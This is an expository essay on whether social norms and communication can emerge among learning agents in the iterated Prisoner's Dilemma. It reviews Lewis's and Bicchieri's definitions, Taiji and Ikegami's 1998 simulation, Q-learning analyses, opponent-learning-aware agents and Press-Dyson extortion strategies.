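# The Prisoner's Dilemma as a setting for social norms and communication to emerge among learning agents

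## The game, the learners, and what would count as a norm

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, are usually credited with discovering the game. In early 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row to see whether people would learn to reach what is now called a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the prison story to explain the game to an audience of psychologists. In his story, two robbers sit in separate cells, and a prosecutor offers each of them freedom for testifying against the other.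 By 2025, a Google Scholar search for the game's name returned 62,000 results, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997).

Much of that literature concerns the repeated game, and many of its players are computer programs. Researchers first used such programs to study how selfish players come to cooperate. Some then hoped that social norms, and perhaps communication, might emerge from the same game. In 1998 Taiji and Ikegami, in *Dynamics of Internal Models in Game Players*, concluded from a simulation that the game is a poor setting for this. Whether they were right depends a lot on what counts as a norm.

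### The payoff table

Four letters describe the payoffs. R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection, T the temptation to defect on a cooperator, and S the "sucker's" payoff of the cooperator on the receiving end. With the customary numbers T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the table looks like this (A's payoff comes first):

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
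| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. A doesn't need to know anything about B to reason this way, not even whether B is rational. The argument works for any payoffs with T > R > P > S.

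Most studies of the repeated game add a second condition, 2R > T + S. Without it, two players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. Here turn-taking earns each player an average of (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 a round, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

Repetition changes the problem because a player can respond to earlier moves. In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, the same two players meet many times and remember what happened. If both know which round is the last, the argument for defection still applies. They will defect in the last round, so nothing they do in the round before can affect it, so they defect there too, and so on back to the start. If the end is uncertain and a further round is likely enough, there is no known last round to reason back from, and steady cooperation can be an equilibrium. Permanent defection can also be an equilibrium,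 as can many mixtures of the two. John Nash sketched most of this in a few sentences of comments on Flood and Dresher's draft.

The best-known strategy for the iterated game is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made it famous around 1980 by inviting game theorists to submit programs to a tournament. Tit-for-tat won, and it won again in a second tournament with 63 entrants, who had all seen the results of the first. Axelrod attributed its success to four properties: it never defects first, it retaliates, it forgives as soon as the other player cooperates again, and other players can easily work out what it is doing.

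Tit-for-tat's reputation has since declined a little. In the closest replication of Axelrod's set-up, part of a series of anniversary tournaments in 2004 and 2005, it came fourteenth out of fifty. It also does badly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other copies the defection, the first copies that, and they keep taking turns defecting, averaging 2.5 points each a round.

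### Programs that learn

Tit-for-tat responds to the other player's moves, but it doesn't learn, because its rule never changes. A learning agent is a program that changes its behaviour with experience. A reinforcement learner makes a move more often if that move has brought it high payoffs. Other agents use an opponent model, an internal prediction of how the other player will respond to their moves, to choose the move that looks best. Taiji and Ikegami's players each built such a model by training a small neural network on the other's moves after every round. In evolutionary simulations, individual programs may learn nothing, but the population changes because programs with high scores leave more copies of themselves. A language model can adapt within its context, the text it is given, which contains the rules and the moves so far, without any change to the numbers that make up the model.

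A learner playing against tit-for-tat faces a fixed strategy, but when two learners play each other, each faces a partner that is also changing, partly in response to it. A defection today earns two extra points but may also teach the partner to defect tomorrow. A learning-aware agent takes this second effect into account, while an ordinary learner treats the partner as a fixed part of the environment.

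### Neighbouring games

Small changes to the four payoffs produce different games with different problems. If the temptation falls from 5 to 2, a player who expects cooperation now wants to cooperate. This game is the Stag Hunt, named after a passage in Rousseau in which two hunters can bring down a stag together or either can catch a hare alone. If the two lowest payoffs are swapped instead, mutual defection becomes the worst result for both players, and the game is Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. In Battle of the Sexes, which does not fit the four letters, two people want to spend the day together, but one prefers the opera and the other prefers golf. Either would rather go along with the other's choice than go alone.

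| Game | Payoff order | Example | Stable outcomes in a single round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | T=5, R=3, P=1, S=0 | both defect |
| Stag Hunt | R above T and P, both above S | T=2, R=3, P=1, S=0 | both cooperate, or both defect |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | T=5, R=3, S=1, P=0 | one defects, the other cooperates (either way round) |
| Battle of the Sexes | own favourite together > other's favourite together > apart | 2, 1, 0 | both at the opera, or both at golf |

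Stag Hunt and Battle of the Sexes are coordination games. They have several stable outcomes, and the players mainly need to settle on the same one, but they can still do badly. In a common version of the Stag Hunt, a shared stag is worth 4, a hare 3 and a failed stag hunt 0. A hunter who thinks the partner is equally likely to choose either does better with the hare, which guarantees 3, than with the stag, which averages 2. In Battle of the Sexes, players without a shared rule can choose at random. In the random equilibrium, each picks their own favourite outing two times in three and expects only 2/3 of a point, less than the 1 they would get from going together to their less favoured outing.

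The Prisoner's Dilemma is a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Some game theorists argue that because mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the game, the problem of getting rational players to cooperate in it has no solution, and anyone interested in difficult but possible cooperation should study the Stag Hunt instead. This objection is strong for a single round but much weaker for the iterated game, where mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium.

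### Habit, convention, norm

If every agent in a simulation ends up doing the same thing, that may be only a regularity and not a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on convention points out that people eat, sleep and breathe, but nobody would call these conventions. Similarly, people in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter, and they would keep wearing them even if their neighbours stopped.

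A convention is a shared, partly arbitrary regularity that each follows because the others do. The standard analysis comes from the philosopher David Lewis, in a book of 1969. According to Lewis, a regularity in a recurring situation is a convention in a population when:

- almost everyone conforms to it and expects almost everyone else to;
- almost everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions;
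- almost everyone prefers that one more person conform, provided that almost everyone does;
- almost everyone would feel the same way about some alternative regularity, incompatible with this one, if that were the general practice;
- all of this is common knowledge, meaning that people know it, know that others know it, and so on.

A convention is arbitrary because an alternative regularity would also have worked. Some groups shake hands, some bow and some kiss on the cheek. Each greeting works, but a group has to settle on one. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) uses this example and describes Lewis's account, together with the work that followed it, as arguably still the received view in philosophy.

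When two players defect on each other in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, their behaviour is regular and each correctly expects it, but it fails Lewis's conditions. Each would much prefer the other to cooperate. And as with the coats in Pittsburgh, neither does it because the other does, since defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player chooses.

Social norms are harder to define. In *The Emergence of Norms* (1977), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that certain types of norm are possible solutions to problems built into the structure of social situations. She described three kinds of situation: Prisoner's Dilemma-type situations, coordination situations and situations of inequality. Piper (1988), in *Review of Edna Ullman-Margalit's The Emergence of Norms*, gives norms of honour, of driving and of private property as the respective examples. Sunstein (2015), in *Where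 Do Norms Come From?*, found the book's treatment of the first two convincing but thought that much work remained on the third.

Piper was less sure what the thesis amounted to, because in places Ullmann-Margalit seems only to match norms with situations. Showing that a norm would solve a problem does not explain how anyone came to have it, and plenty of norms solve nothing or do harm. An experiment with learning agents can at least examine how norms arise, which this matching leaves out.

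The most exact definition, and the one that bears most directly on this game, is that of the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Grammar of Society*. The book's opening chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, starts from a rule for some type of mixed-motive situation. The rule is a social norm in a population if a large enough part of that population meets two conditions:

1. **Contingency.** They know that the rule exists and applies to situations of this type.
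2. **Conditional preference.** They prefer to follow the rule, provided that they hold two expectations. The empirical expectation is that enough others follow it. The normative expectation is that enough others expect them to follow it. For some people this suffices; others also need to believe that those who expect compliance want it too and may punish or reward.

A norm in this sense can exist without anyone visibly following it. Bicchieri's example is the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull described in 1972. They hunted alone and in secret to avoid sharing with anyone they met, and mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and later claim a favour in return. The Ik had a norm of reciprocity but went to great lengths to avoid situations where it applied, so an observer counting acts of sharing would have found hardly any and might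 have concluded that they had no such norm.

Conversely, players may cooperate for reasons other than a norm. An altruist cooperates even with a known defector. A benevolent player enjoys helping and would rather take a small loss than cheat. To separate the benevolent player from the norm-follower, Bicchieri proposes an experiment in which the subject learns that the other player will do the opposite of whatever the subject does, so the subject must either exploit or be exploited. The benevolent player should accept the loss, while someone who cooperates only because a norm applies has no reason to. This concern applies to artificial agents, since a programmer can make two of them cooperate by adding each one's payoff to the other's reward. *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms* (Bicchieri and Sontuoso, 2020) more generally distinguishes social preferences, which are stable dispositions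 towards a fixed principle, from norms, which belong to a group and work through what its members expect of each other.

### What a norm does to the payoffs

Bicchieri's claim about the Prisoner's Dilemma is that a norm of cooperation, where people follow it, turns the game into a coordination game. The appendix to *The Rules We Live By* contains a utility function that makes this precise. Each player has a sensitivity to the norm, k, which is zero or larger. As long as nobody breaks the rule, a player's utility is just the payoff in the table. When somebody does break it, the utility of a player with sensitivity k becomes

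U = own payoff − k × (what the victim would have received if the rule-breaker had complied − what the victim did receive).

That is the two-player version. With more players, the bracket contains the largest loss that the breach causes to anyone other than the rule-breaker.

The rule here is to cooperate with a cooperator. It prescribes nothing towards a defector, so mutual defection breaks no rule and is still worth 1. Mutual cooperation is still worth 3. A player who defects on a cooperator collects 5 but costs the victim 3 − 0 = 3, and so ends up with 5 − 3k. The victim's utility falls as well, from 0 to −3k, because being sensitive to a norm includes minding when others break it at one's expense. If both players have the same k, the table becomes:

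| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | −3k, 5 − 3k |
| **A defects** | 5 − 3k, −3k | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now the better reply to a cooperator if 3 > 5 − 3k, that is, if k > 2/3. In general, k must exceed (T − R)/(R − S), the cheat's gain divided by the victim's loss. Defecting is still the better reply to a defector for any value of k, because 1 > −3k. The game therefore has two equilibria when k > 2/3, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. With k = 1, the four payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and −3, in the same order as in a Stag Hunt.

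So even a player who cares about the norm needs some confidence in the partner. On this table, a player with k = 1 should cooperate only if the chance that the other will cooperate is at least 4/5. With k = 2 the threshold drops to 7/11, or about 64 per cent, and it stays above one half however large k becomes. (The appendix gives one half as the point at which a norm-follower cooperates. With its slightly different numbers, the threshold only approaches one half as k grows, and its example player, with k = 2, would need 5/7.) This need for confidence fits a familiar pattern in laboratory experiments, where people cooperate a lot at the start of repeated games of this kind but quickly stop once a few players defect.

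On this account, conventions solve problems that are coordination problems from the start, while social norms apply only where private interest conflicts with the common interest. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard case of such a conflict, which is a reason to study norms in this game rather than dismiss it for its payoffs alone.

This theory does not settle the matter, though, because it takes the value of k as given and describes players who already have the right expectations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) acknowledges that the theory does not explain how players form these expectations. Lahno (2016), in *Norms as Equilibria*, goes further and doubts that a pure theory of rational choice can ever fully account for the motivating power of norms. Other philosophers define norms by attitudes. In their view, a principle is a norm in a group when many members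 hold attitudes that support it and many know that the others do. This is even harder to check for a program with no obvious attitudes.

Bicchieri's definition is easier to apply to machines than it looks, because she treats beliefs and preferences as dispositions. A trader on the floor of a stock exchange signals an order with her fingers without thinking, but she is disposed to stop if the other traders stop using the signals. An experimenter can test a program for such a disposition by changing its partners, or the information it receives about them, and watching whether its behaviour changes.

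### A working test

The trader's fingers are also an example of communication, which here means a signal that changes what the receiver does. A message that looks meaningful to a human reader does not count if it leaves the receiver's behaviour unchanged. Researchers can test for this by suppressing or altering the signal and checking whether the behaviour changes. Moves in the game can also be signals. In the 2004 tournament, a team from Southampton University entered 60 programs that recognised one another by their first five to ten moves, after which one partner let itself be exploited so that the other would win. But a move also changes the payoffs, so it is often hard to tell whether a player is sending a message or just taking the points.

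Four questions help sort the experiments. Conventions and social norms have different requirements, so a case can be of interest without passing on all four.

- **Is the rule shared across a population?** Two players who have got used to each other may have an understanding, but Lewis and Bicchieri both define their terms for a population. A good sign is that an agent applies the rule to partners it has never met.
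- **Could a different rule have arisen?** If every run of a simulation ends in the same place, the payoffs or the learning method may have forced the result. A convention requires a live alternative. A social norm requires at least that the agents could have failed to acquire it, as they could when mutual defection is also an equilibrium.
- **Do breaches draw a response from someone other than the victim?** With only two players, defection is both the offence and the sole available punishment. When tit-for-tat answers a defection with a defection, nothing in the record of moves separates a sanction, a cost imposed for breaking a rule, from ordinary self-defence. A bystander who pays to punish is much clearer evidence. The absence of one proves less, since people follow some norms without any threat of sanctions.
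- **Does behaviour depend on expectations or signals about what is required?** Tit-for-tat depends on what the partner did last, which is at most the empirical half of Bicchieri's condition. The normative half calls for an agent that acts differently when it learns what others think it ought to do, even if their past moves and all the payoffs stay the same.

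## The 1998 simulation behind the objection

Taiji and Ikegami wanted to explain social norms without an outside punisher. Earlier studies had traced norms to particular strategies, such as tit-for-tat, or to sanctions, such as Axelrod's rule of punishing those who fail to punish. Taiji and Ikegami suspected that norms come from within the players, as they form pictures of one another and act on them, so they built players that could predict and plan and had them play the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. Their paper appeared in *Physica D* in October 1999.

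### Predicting and planning

Each player has a small recurrent neural network, which feeds some of its outputs back into itself and so carries a memory from one round to the next. The network receives the player's own last move, with 0 for cooperation and 1 for defection, and produces a number between 0 and 1 as its prediction of the opponent's next move. The program rounds this number to the nearer of the two moves. The formula for each output is

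zᵢ(n) = g(wᵢ y(n) + wᵢ⁰),

where y(n) is the player's last move and g squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The output z₀ is the prediction, and the other outputs hold the memory. The unusual part is that the weights wᵢ and wᵢ⁰ are not constant. A second network computes them in every round from the memory outputs of the round before, so the same move can lead to different predictions depending on what came earlier. Tit-for-tat hardly needs this, but tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, does, because the network has to keep track of whether a defection is the first or the second.

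After every round, the program retrains the network on the history so far. It measures the error as

E(n) = Σ λⁿ⁻ᵏ (z₀(k) − d(k))², summed over all rounds k from 1 to n,

where d(k) is the opponent's actual move in round k. The factor λ makes old rounds count for less. It was 0.9 in most of the simulations, so the latest round counts in full, a round ten rounds back counts for about 35 per cent and one thirty rounds back for about 4 per cent. The program then makes 200 to 400 small adjustments to reduce the error, starting from the weights it had after the previous round.

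The simpler player, which the paper calls "pure reductionist Bob", treats its opponent as a machine that follows a fixed rule. Before each round, Bob goes through all 1,024 possible strings of ten moves. For each string, the network predicts the opponent's replies one after another, and Bob adds up the points it would collect. Bob then picks the string with the highest total, makes its move, retrains the network and plans again.

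"Clever Alice" assumes that its opponent is a Bob. A Bob has a network that predicts Alice's moves, so Alice trains a network to predict its own moves and treats it as a copy of Bob's. Alice then works out how Bob would react to each sequence of moves, and chooses moves that give Bob a favourable picture of Alice. This takes so much computation that Alice plans only four moves ahead, which leaves 16 sequences to compare. Alice is an early example of a learning-aware agent.

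### A one-point margin

The paper does not give its payoffs, but the usual ones (5, 3, 1 and 0) show how Bob's planning works. Suppose both players have just cooperated and Bob's network predicts tit-for-tat perfectly. The best ten-round plan is then to cooperate nine times and defect in the last round, which earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points. The defection appears to have no downside because the plan ends before the opponent can respond.

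A plan that opens with defection earns 5 points in the first round, but Bob must then cooperate while the other player defects, for 0 points, to restore cooperation. It can then cooperate seven times and defect at the end, for a total of 5 + 0 + 21 + 5 = 31. This is one point less than the plan that opens with cooperation, so Bob cooperates. Bob never reaches the defection at the end of the plan because it makes a new plan before every round, which keeps the defection nine rounds away.

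The margin equals 2R − (T + S), the difference between cooperating twice and defecting once and then making up for it. Longer plans do not widen it. If the network's predictions change, the best plan can change too:

| What the network predicts | Best total if Bob opens with cooperation | Best total if Bob opens with defection |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 32 | 31 |
| Tit-for-tat, except that a defection right now goes unanswered | 32 | 34 |
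| The opponent always cooperates | 48 | 50 |
| The opponent always defects | 9 | 10 |

Bob cooperates only in the first case. In the second case, a single wrong prediction is enough to make it defect.

Mutual cooperation also makes such errors hard to detect. As long as both players keep cooperating, a tit-for-tat player and one that always cooperates leave the same record. Only a defection would show the difference, and with λ = 0.9 the most recent defection loses a tenth of its remaining weight every round.

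### From tit-for-tat to mutual defection

Taiji and Ikegami first tested the learning player against opponents with fixed rules. Against tit-for-tat, it learned the rule from about ten scripted opening moves and then cooperated for more than 100 rounds. This worked for nearly all openings, and the rare exceptions included those with only cooperation or only defection, which give the network nothing to compare.

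Against tit-for-two-tats, the player cooperated three times after the scripted opening, then alternated between defection and cooperation. This is the best reply to an opponent that ignores single defections, and it averages 4 points a round with the usual payoffs. The player evidently has no preference for cooperation for its own sake. A third opponent responded to a defection like either tit-for-tat or tit-for-two-tats, at random. The network could not predict this opponent's moves exactly, but its outputs after a defection spread out between 0 and 1, and both sides settled into full cooperation.

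Two learning players fared worse. To start two Bobs off cooperatively, Taiji and Ikegami trained each one over 20 scripted rounds to predict that the other would play tit-for-tat. At first the two mostly cooperated, but within ten rounds their models of each other had become blurred. One Bob's network settled on a clear rule after 18 rounds but soon lost it. Defections became more frequent, with no obvious pattern, and after about 210 rounds both players defected every time. These networks had four memory outputs. With only two outputs, the players reached full defection after 90 rounds, because a small network tends to oversimplify and soon classes its opponent as always defecting.

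Two Alices also started from tit-for-tat, meaning that each assumed the other regarded it as a tit-for-tat player. Each therefore calculated that the other would tolerate an occasional defection, so both defected and cooperation broke down quickly. Sometimes an Alice cooperated to teach the other to cooperate, which is the nearest thing to communication in the simulation. But each taught as if the other were a Bob, when it was another Alice. After 41 rounds their models were still complicated, and in the end they too defected permanently.

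When Alice played Bob, the two kept up a lopsided collaboration for about 50 rounds. Alice's model was accurate enough to show how often it could defect without losing Bob's cooperation, and it defected that often. To see why this ended, Taiji and Ikegami compared Bob's model of Alice with Alice's copy of that model. They fed every possible string of n moves into both networks and averaged the squared difference between the outputs:

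l = 2⁻ⁿ Σ (output of Alice's network − output of Bob's network)².

If the two networks always agree, l is 0, and it stayed small while the collaboration lasted. Then the networks' predictions diverged, Alice misjudged how much Bob would tolerate, and Bob began to defect. The networks did not agree again until both predicted permanent defection.

### Many models, one history

Taiji and Ikegami base their explanation on the fact that many different models can fit the same history. To show this, they plotted the training error along a line through the space of possible networks, which by their count has 72 dimensions when there are four memory outputs. At the start, when each player's model was tit-for-tat, the curve was smooth and had a single dip. A few dozen rounds later it had many dips of similar depth, each representing a different model that fitted the recent moves about equally well.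 Each new round raised the error of the current model, sometimes by enough to push the network into another dip. The player's plans then changed abruptly, even though the opponent might have done nothing unusual. Near the end, when both sides were defecting, the curve became simple again.

A single network can have the same problem without any opponent. In a later experiment, reported in *Dynamical Recognizerモデルを用いた学習の非決定性の問題と空間/時間認識の構造*, Ikegami trained this type of network on sequences of zeros and ones that fitted two rules. The network could track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even, or simply compare the two digits in front of it. Whether it learned a rule at all, and which one, was sensitive to small differences in its starting weights. One network reproduced its training examples without learning to tell odd from even. Changing a trained network's weights by a few per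 cent and retraining it on the same examples could also lead it to a different rule.

If the opponent also learns, there may be no correct model of it to find. Bob looks for a fixed rule behind the other player's moves, but another Bob changes its behaviour every round in response to the first, and neither takes its own influence into account. Alice can model a Bob but not another Alice. Modelling an Alice would take a third kind of player, modelling that player would take a fourth, and so on without end. In Taiji and Ikegami's view, players of this kind can never fully understand each other, and permanent defection is the only state in which their predictions become correct and stay correct.

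They doubted that this was unique to neural networks. With Gentaro Morimoto, they had run similar simulations in which the players modelled each other as finite automata, machines with a limited number of internal states. Those simulations also went through long, complicated phases.

They concluded that the iterated game is a "poor interactive way to achieve social norms", and that players can hardly maintain cooperation in it without extra norms or some communication beyond their moves. They recommended games with many players and more complex actions. With several players, each would have to model the relationships among the others as well as a single opponent, and coalitions, threats and altruism could then emerge. They hoped language might appear as a side effect. Ikegami and Taiji later put the same kind of player into simulated conversations, in *A Study on Emergence of Game and dynamical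 Complexity*.

### Cooperation in the same game

The same paper describes ways to get cooperation without leaving the Prisoner's Dilemma, one of which is to stop learning early. The players that used finite automata stopped revising their model of the opponent once it was nearly perfect, and several cooperative states then became stable. In some of these states, each player had a wrong model of the other, but nothing happened that would have corrected it. Taiji and Ikegami add that the neural-network players could stop learning in the same way.

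Players can also reach cooperation if they may choose any model that fits well enough, rather than always the best-fitting one. Ikegami and Taiji, in *Research on Generation of Internal Models in Games and Their Dynamics*, describe the result as a tree of "possible worlds", in which the future course of the game splits wherever equally accurate models lead to different moves. The original players' course leads to permanent defection, but courses close to it lead to cooperation, with each player treating the other as tit-for-tat. KAKEN (1999), a Japanese database of publicly funded research, lists an early version of this work under the same project. In that version, Ikegami and Taiji allowed only a limited number of models and searched through all of them. This ruled out the training method as the cause of the results, and they still found several routes to mutual cooperation.

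*Dynamics of Learning Agents in Dilemma Games* (Taiji and Ikegami, 1999) found that different payoff tables lead to different sets of possible worlds, and that some of these can sustain cooperation between players that each take the other for tit-for-tat. This may be because the margin in favour of cooperating with a tit-for-tat player depends on the payoffs. If the reward for mutual cooperation rises from 3 to 4 and the other payoffs stay the same, the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the margin grows from one point to three.

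### Does the failure belong to the game?

The runs in the 1998 paper differed in network size, planning method and type of opponent, but all used the same game. The paper therefore doesn't show whether the same players would do better in a different game, which one would want to know before blaming the game. The figures of 210 and 90 rounds also come from individual runs, and the paper gives no averages.

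The Stag Hunt is a natural comparison because it has a smaller temptation to defect. A Bob in that game would still cooperate if it mistook a tit-for-tat player for one that always cooperates, because cooperation is the best reply to both. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same mistake leads it to defect, so the payoffs probably contributed to the collapse. But this reasoning covers only one kind of error, and two Bobs in a Stag Hunt might still gradually come to predict defection.

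The project later included a second game with richer actions, though not as a controlled test. Each player moves along its own line and tries to gain an advantageous position over the other. Ikegami and Taiji report that self-interested players showed some altruistic behaviour. Cooperation again depended on how the players learned. They had to keep changing their models of each other, or they ended in a static equilibrium without cooperation. Modelling each other as tit-for-tat was not enough.

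Much of the evidence in the original paper also points to the learners as the cause. Taiji and Ikegami trace the first break in cooperation between the two Bobs to the training procedure. While both players cooperate, their moves agree with the tit-for-tat models they started with, so sufficiently smooth learning would have left those models almost unchanged. But the program adjusts the weights in finite steps, which moved the models away from tit-for-tat. The players' memories also differed between experiments. The player that cooperated with a real tit-for-tat opponent for 100 rounds had λ = 0.95, while the two Bobs had λ = 0.9, which Taiji and Ikegami chose so that the players could forget their initial training. This difference may explain some of the contrast between fixed and learning opponents.

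The remedies also suggest that the failure comes from how the players learn, since two of the three change the learning and the third changes only the numbers in the payoff table. Other learners have reached different outcomes in the same game. In the simulations in *Exploitation by asymmetry of information reference in coevolutionary learning* (Fujimoto and Kaneko, 2021), pairs of learners ended in cooperation, defection or exploitation, depending on their starting strategies. Taiji and Ikegami themselves attribute a game's complexity to its players rather than its payoff table in their introduction, and on that view the players are the obvious place to look for the cause of the failure.

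The 1998 simulation shows that these particular learners, with these settings, could not sustain cooperation. Taiji and Ikegami treat lasting cooperation as the sign of a norm, which is hard to defend because two Bobs that cooperated forever would still have had no population to share a rule with and no bystander to punish a breach. The later runs are better evidence on whether a different outcome could have arisen, because small differences in the choice of model led to either cooperation or defection.

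The players' use of expectations is the closest they come to having a norm. Bob cooperates only while its network predicts that the other player will cooperate in return, which is a rough counterpart of Bicchieri's empirical expectation. Alice goes further and acts on its calculation of what Bob expects Alice to do, but that expectation is only a forecast of Alice's next moves. Neither player can represent what the other thinks it ought to do, and a different payoff table would not have changed that.

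## Whether better learners cooperate in the unchanged game

Other learners played the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma before Bob and Alice, and far more capable ones have played it since. If some of these learners keep cooperating under the same rules, the game alone cannot explain why Bob and Alice stopped. The simplest learners are a good place to start, because we can work out on paper how some of them will end up playing.

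### Learning from payoffs alone

In Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, an agent keeps a running estimate, the Q-value, of the total payoff each move will bring in each situation, including later rounds. It raises the estimate when a move does better than expected and lowers it when the move does worse, without modeling its opponent. Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested a variety of Q-learners against tit-for-tat, and all of them learned to play optimally. Q-learners had more trouble when they played each other.

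Sandholm and Crites varied how many past moves the agents saw, how they stored what they learned, and how long they kept trying random moves. Agents with longer histories and longer exploration did best, as did agents that stored their estimates in a lookup table with one entry for each recent history. The other agents used a recurrent network, the kind of memory Bob had, which can in theory use events from any point in the past.

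Agents with no memory of earlier moves always learned to defect. That looks inevitable. A player that cannot remember a defection cannot punish it, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and once two learners settle down, each should be playing a best reply to the other. But Waltman and Kaymak (2006), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning*, proved that memoryless Q-learners can settle on cooperation anyway. Such an agent has only two estimates, one for each move, and updates the one it has just used:

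Q(move) ← (1 − α) Q(move) + α × payoff.

The proof sets the learning rate α to 1, so each estimate is the reward the agent got the last time it made that move. It also assumes that the agents rarely explore, so they almost always make the move with the higher estimate. The result depends on how they explore. An "ε-greedy" agent makes a random move with a small fixed probability ε. A "Boltzmann" agent chooses each move with a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the move's estimate and τ is a small number, so the lower a move's estimate, the less often the agent tries it.

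Suppose both agents are cooperating and each got P the last time it defected. If one of them slips and defects, its partner gets S and starts defecting. Three rounds later both are defecting, and both remember that they got S the last time they cooperated. If only one of them tries cooperating again, it gets S again, so cooperation can return only if both try it in the same round.

So one slip destroys cooperation and it takes two simultaneous slips to restore it. For ε-greedy agents all slips are equally likely, two at once are far rarer than one, and the pair ends up defecting whatever the payoffs. For Boltzmann agents, a slip out of cooperation looks like a loss of R − P, and each of the two slips out of defection looks like a loss of P − S. They settle on cooperation if

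R − P > 2(P − S)

and on defection if the inequality points the other way. The temptation T does not appear at all. With the customary payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both sides equal 2, which puts the standard Prisoner's Dilemma exactly on the boundary. There the theory has the agents cooperating a third of the time.

Waltman and Kaymak then ran simulations of 500,000 rounds, gradually reducing exploration and testing several learning rates. The table shows how many runs out of 50 ended with both agents cooperating.

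| S, P, R, T | Prediction for Boltzmann agents | Boltzmann, α = 0.05 / 0.2 / 0.5 / 1 | ε-greedy, α = 0.05 / 0.2 / 0.5 / 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 9, 10 | cooperation | 48 / 50 / 50 / 50 | 48 / 30 / 1 / 0 |
| 0, 2, 9, 10 | cooperation | 1 / 50 / 49 / 49 | 13 / 2 / 0 / 0 |
| 0, 2, 6, 10 | boundary | 0 / 0 / 9 / 10 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 |
| 0, 3, 6, 10 | defection | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 |

The predictions hold up well at α = 1 and less well for slow learners. In the first row, an ε-greedy pair almost always cooperates at one learning rate and never at another. Someone who tested only one of those rates could mistake an effect of α for a general result about the Prisoner's Dilemma.

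This cooperation is also odd because neither agent knows what its partner did in the last round, so neither can be returning a favour. Each cooperates because cooperating happened to earn a higher reward the last time it tried.

In their survey *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas*, Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge (2024) conclude that reinforcement learning alone may not be enough to produce cooperation, and that researchers usually add something to encourage it. Many of these additions, such as sanctions, reputations or a choice of partners, change the players' surroundings, but a few change only the learner. One is to give each agent an aspiration level, a payoff it treats as satisfactory and adjusts with experience. Karandikar and colleagues proved in 1998 that, in a class of games that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma, two such agents end up cooperating most of the time, depending on how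 fast their aspirations adjust. Another is to have agents learn strategies for the repeated game instead of single moves, so that they can respond to the partner's past moves.

### Taking the partner's learning into account

In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues described a learning-aware agent in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Let θ₁ and θ₂ stand for the two players' adjustable settings and V₁ for the first player's expected total payoff. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ in whatever direction raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂). Foerster's agent instead tries to raise

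V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the step that the other player is about to take to improve its own payoff. That step depends on θ₁, because what the second player learns depends on how the first one plays. Two of these agents learned to play tit-for-tat and cooperated, while pairs of ordinary learners ended up defecting.

Foerster's agents are similar to Alice and share its flaw. Each assumes that its partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when both are learning-aware. Two Alices made this mistake about each other and ended in permanent defection, but Foerster's agents cooperated despite it, so a wrong model of the partner evidently does not by itself prevent cooperation. The designs otherwise differed a great deal. Alice relearned its model of its partner in the middle of a single game, whereas Foerster's agents adjusted whole strategies over many games.

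Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, object to this inconsistency and to the requirement that the agent know its partner's learning rule in advance. Other researchers had avoided the second problem by dividing the players into fast and slow learners. The slow learner watches the fast one change over many updates and finds out by trial and error how to steer it, but somebody has to decide which agent gets which role.

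### Extortion

What a player should do with the power to steer a learner is a slightly unpleasant question. William Press and Freeman Dyson answered it in 2012, when they discovered strategies for the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma that guarantee a player a fixed multiple of its partner's gains. For the customary payoffs and a multiple of 3, one such strategy looks only at the last round:

| Last round | Probability that the extorter cooperates |
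|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Against a partner that always cooperates, the extorter cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average. It therefore earns (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11, or about 3.73 a round, and the partner earns (7 × 3)/11, or about 1.91. Measured from the 1 point that each would get from mutual defection, the extorter gains 2.73 and the partner 0.91, a third as much. Press and Dyson proved that the ratio holds in the long run whatever the partner does:

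extorter's payoff − 1 = 3 × (partner's payoff − 1).

A player facing an extortionate strategy can refuse to cooperate, but then both players get 1. It does best by cooperating every time, which earns it 1.91. A learner that adjusts its play to raise its own payoff will gradually move towards full cooperation, so extortion works best against a player that learns.

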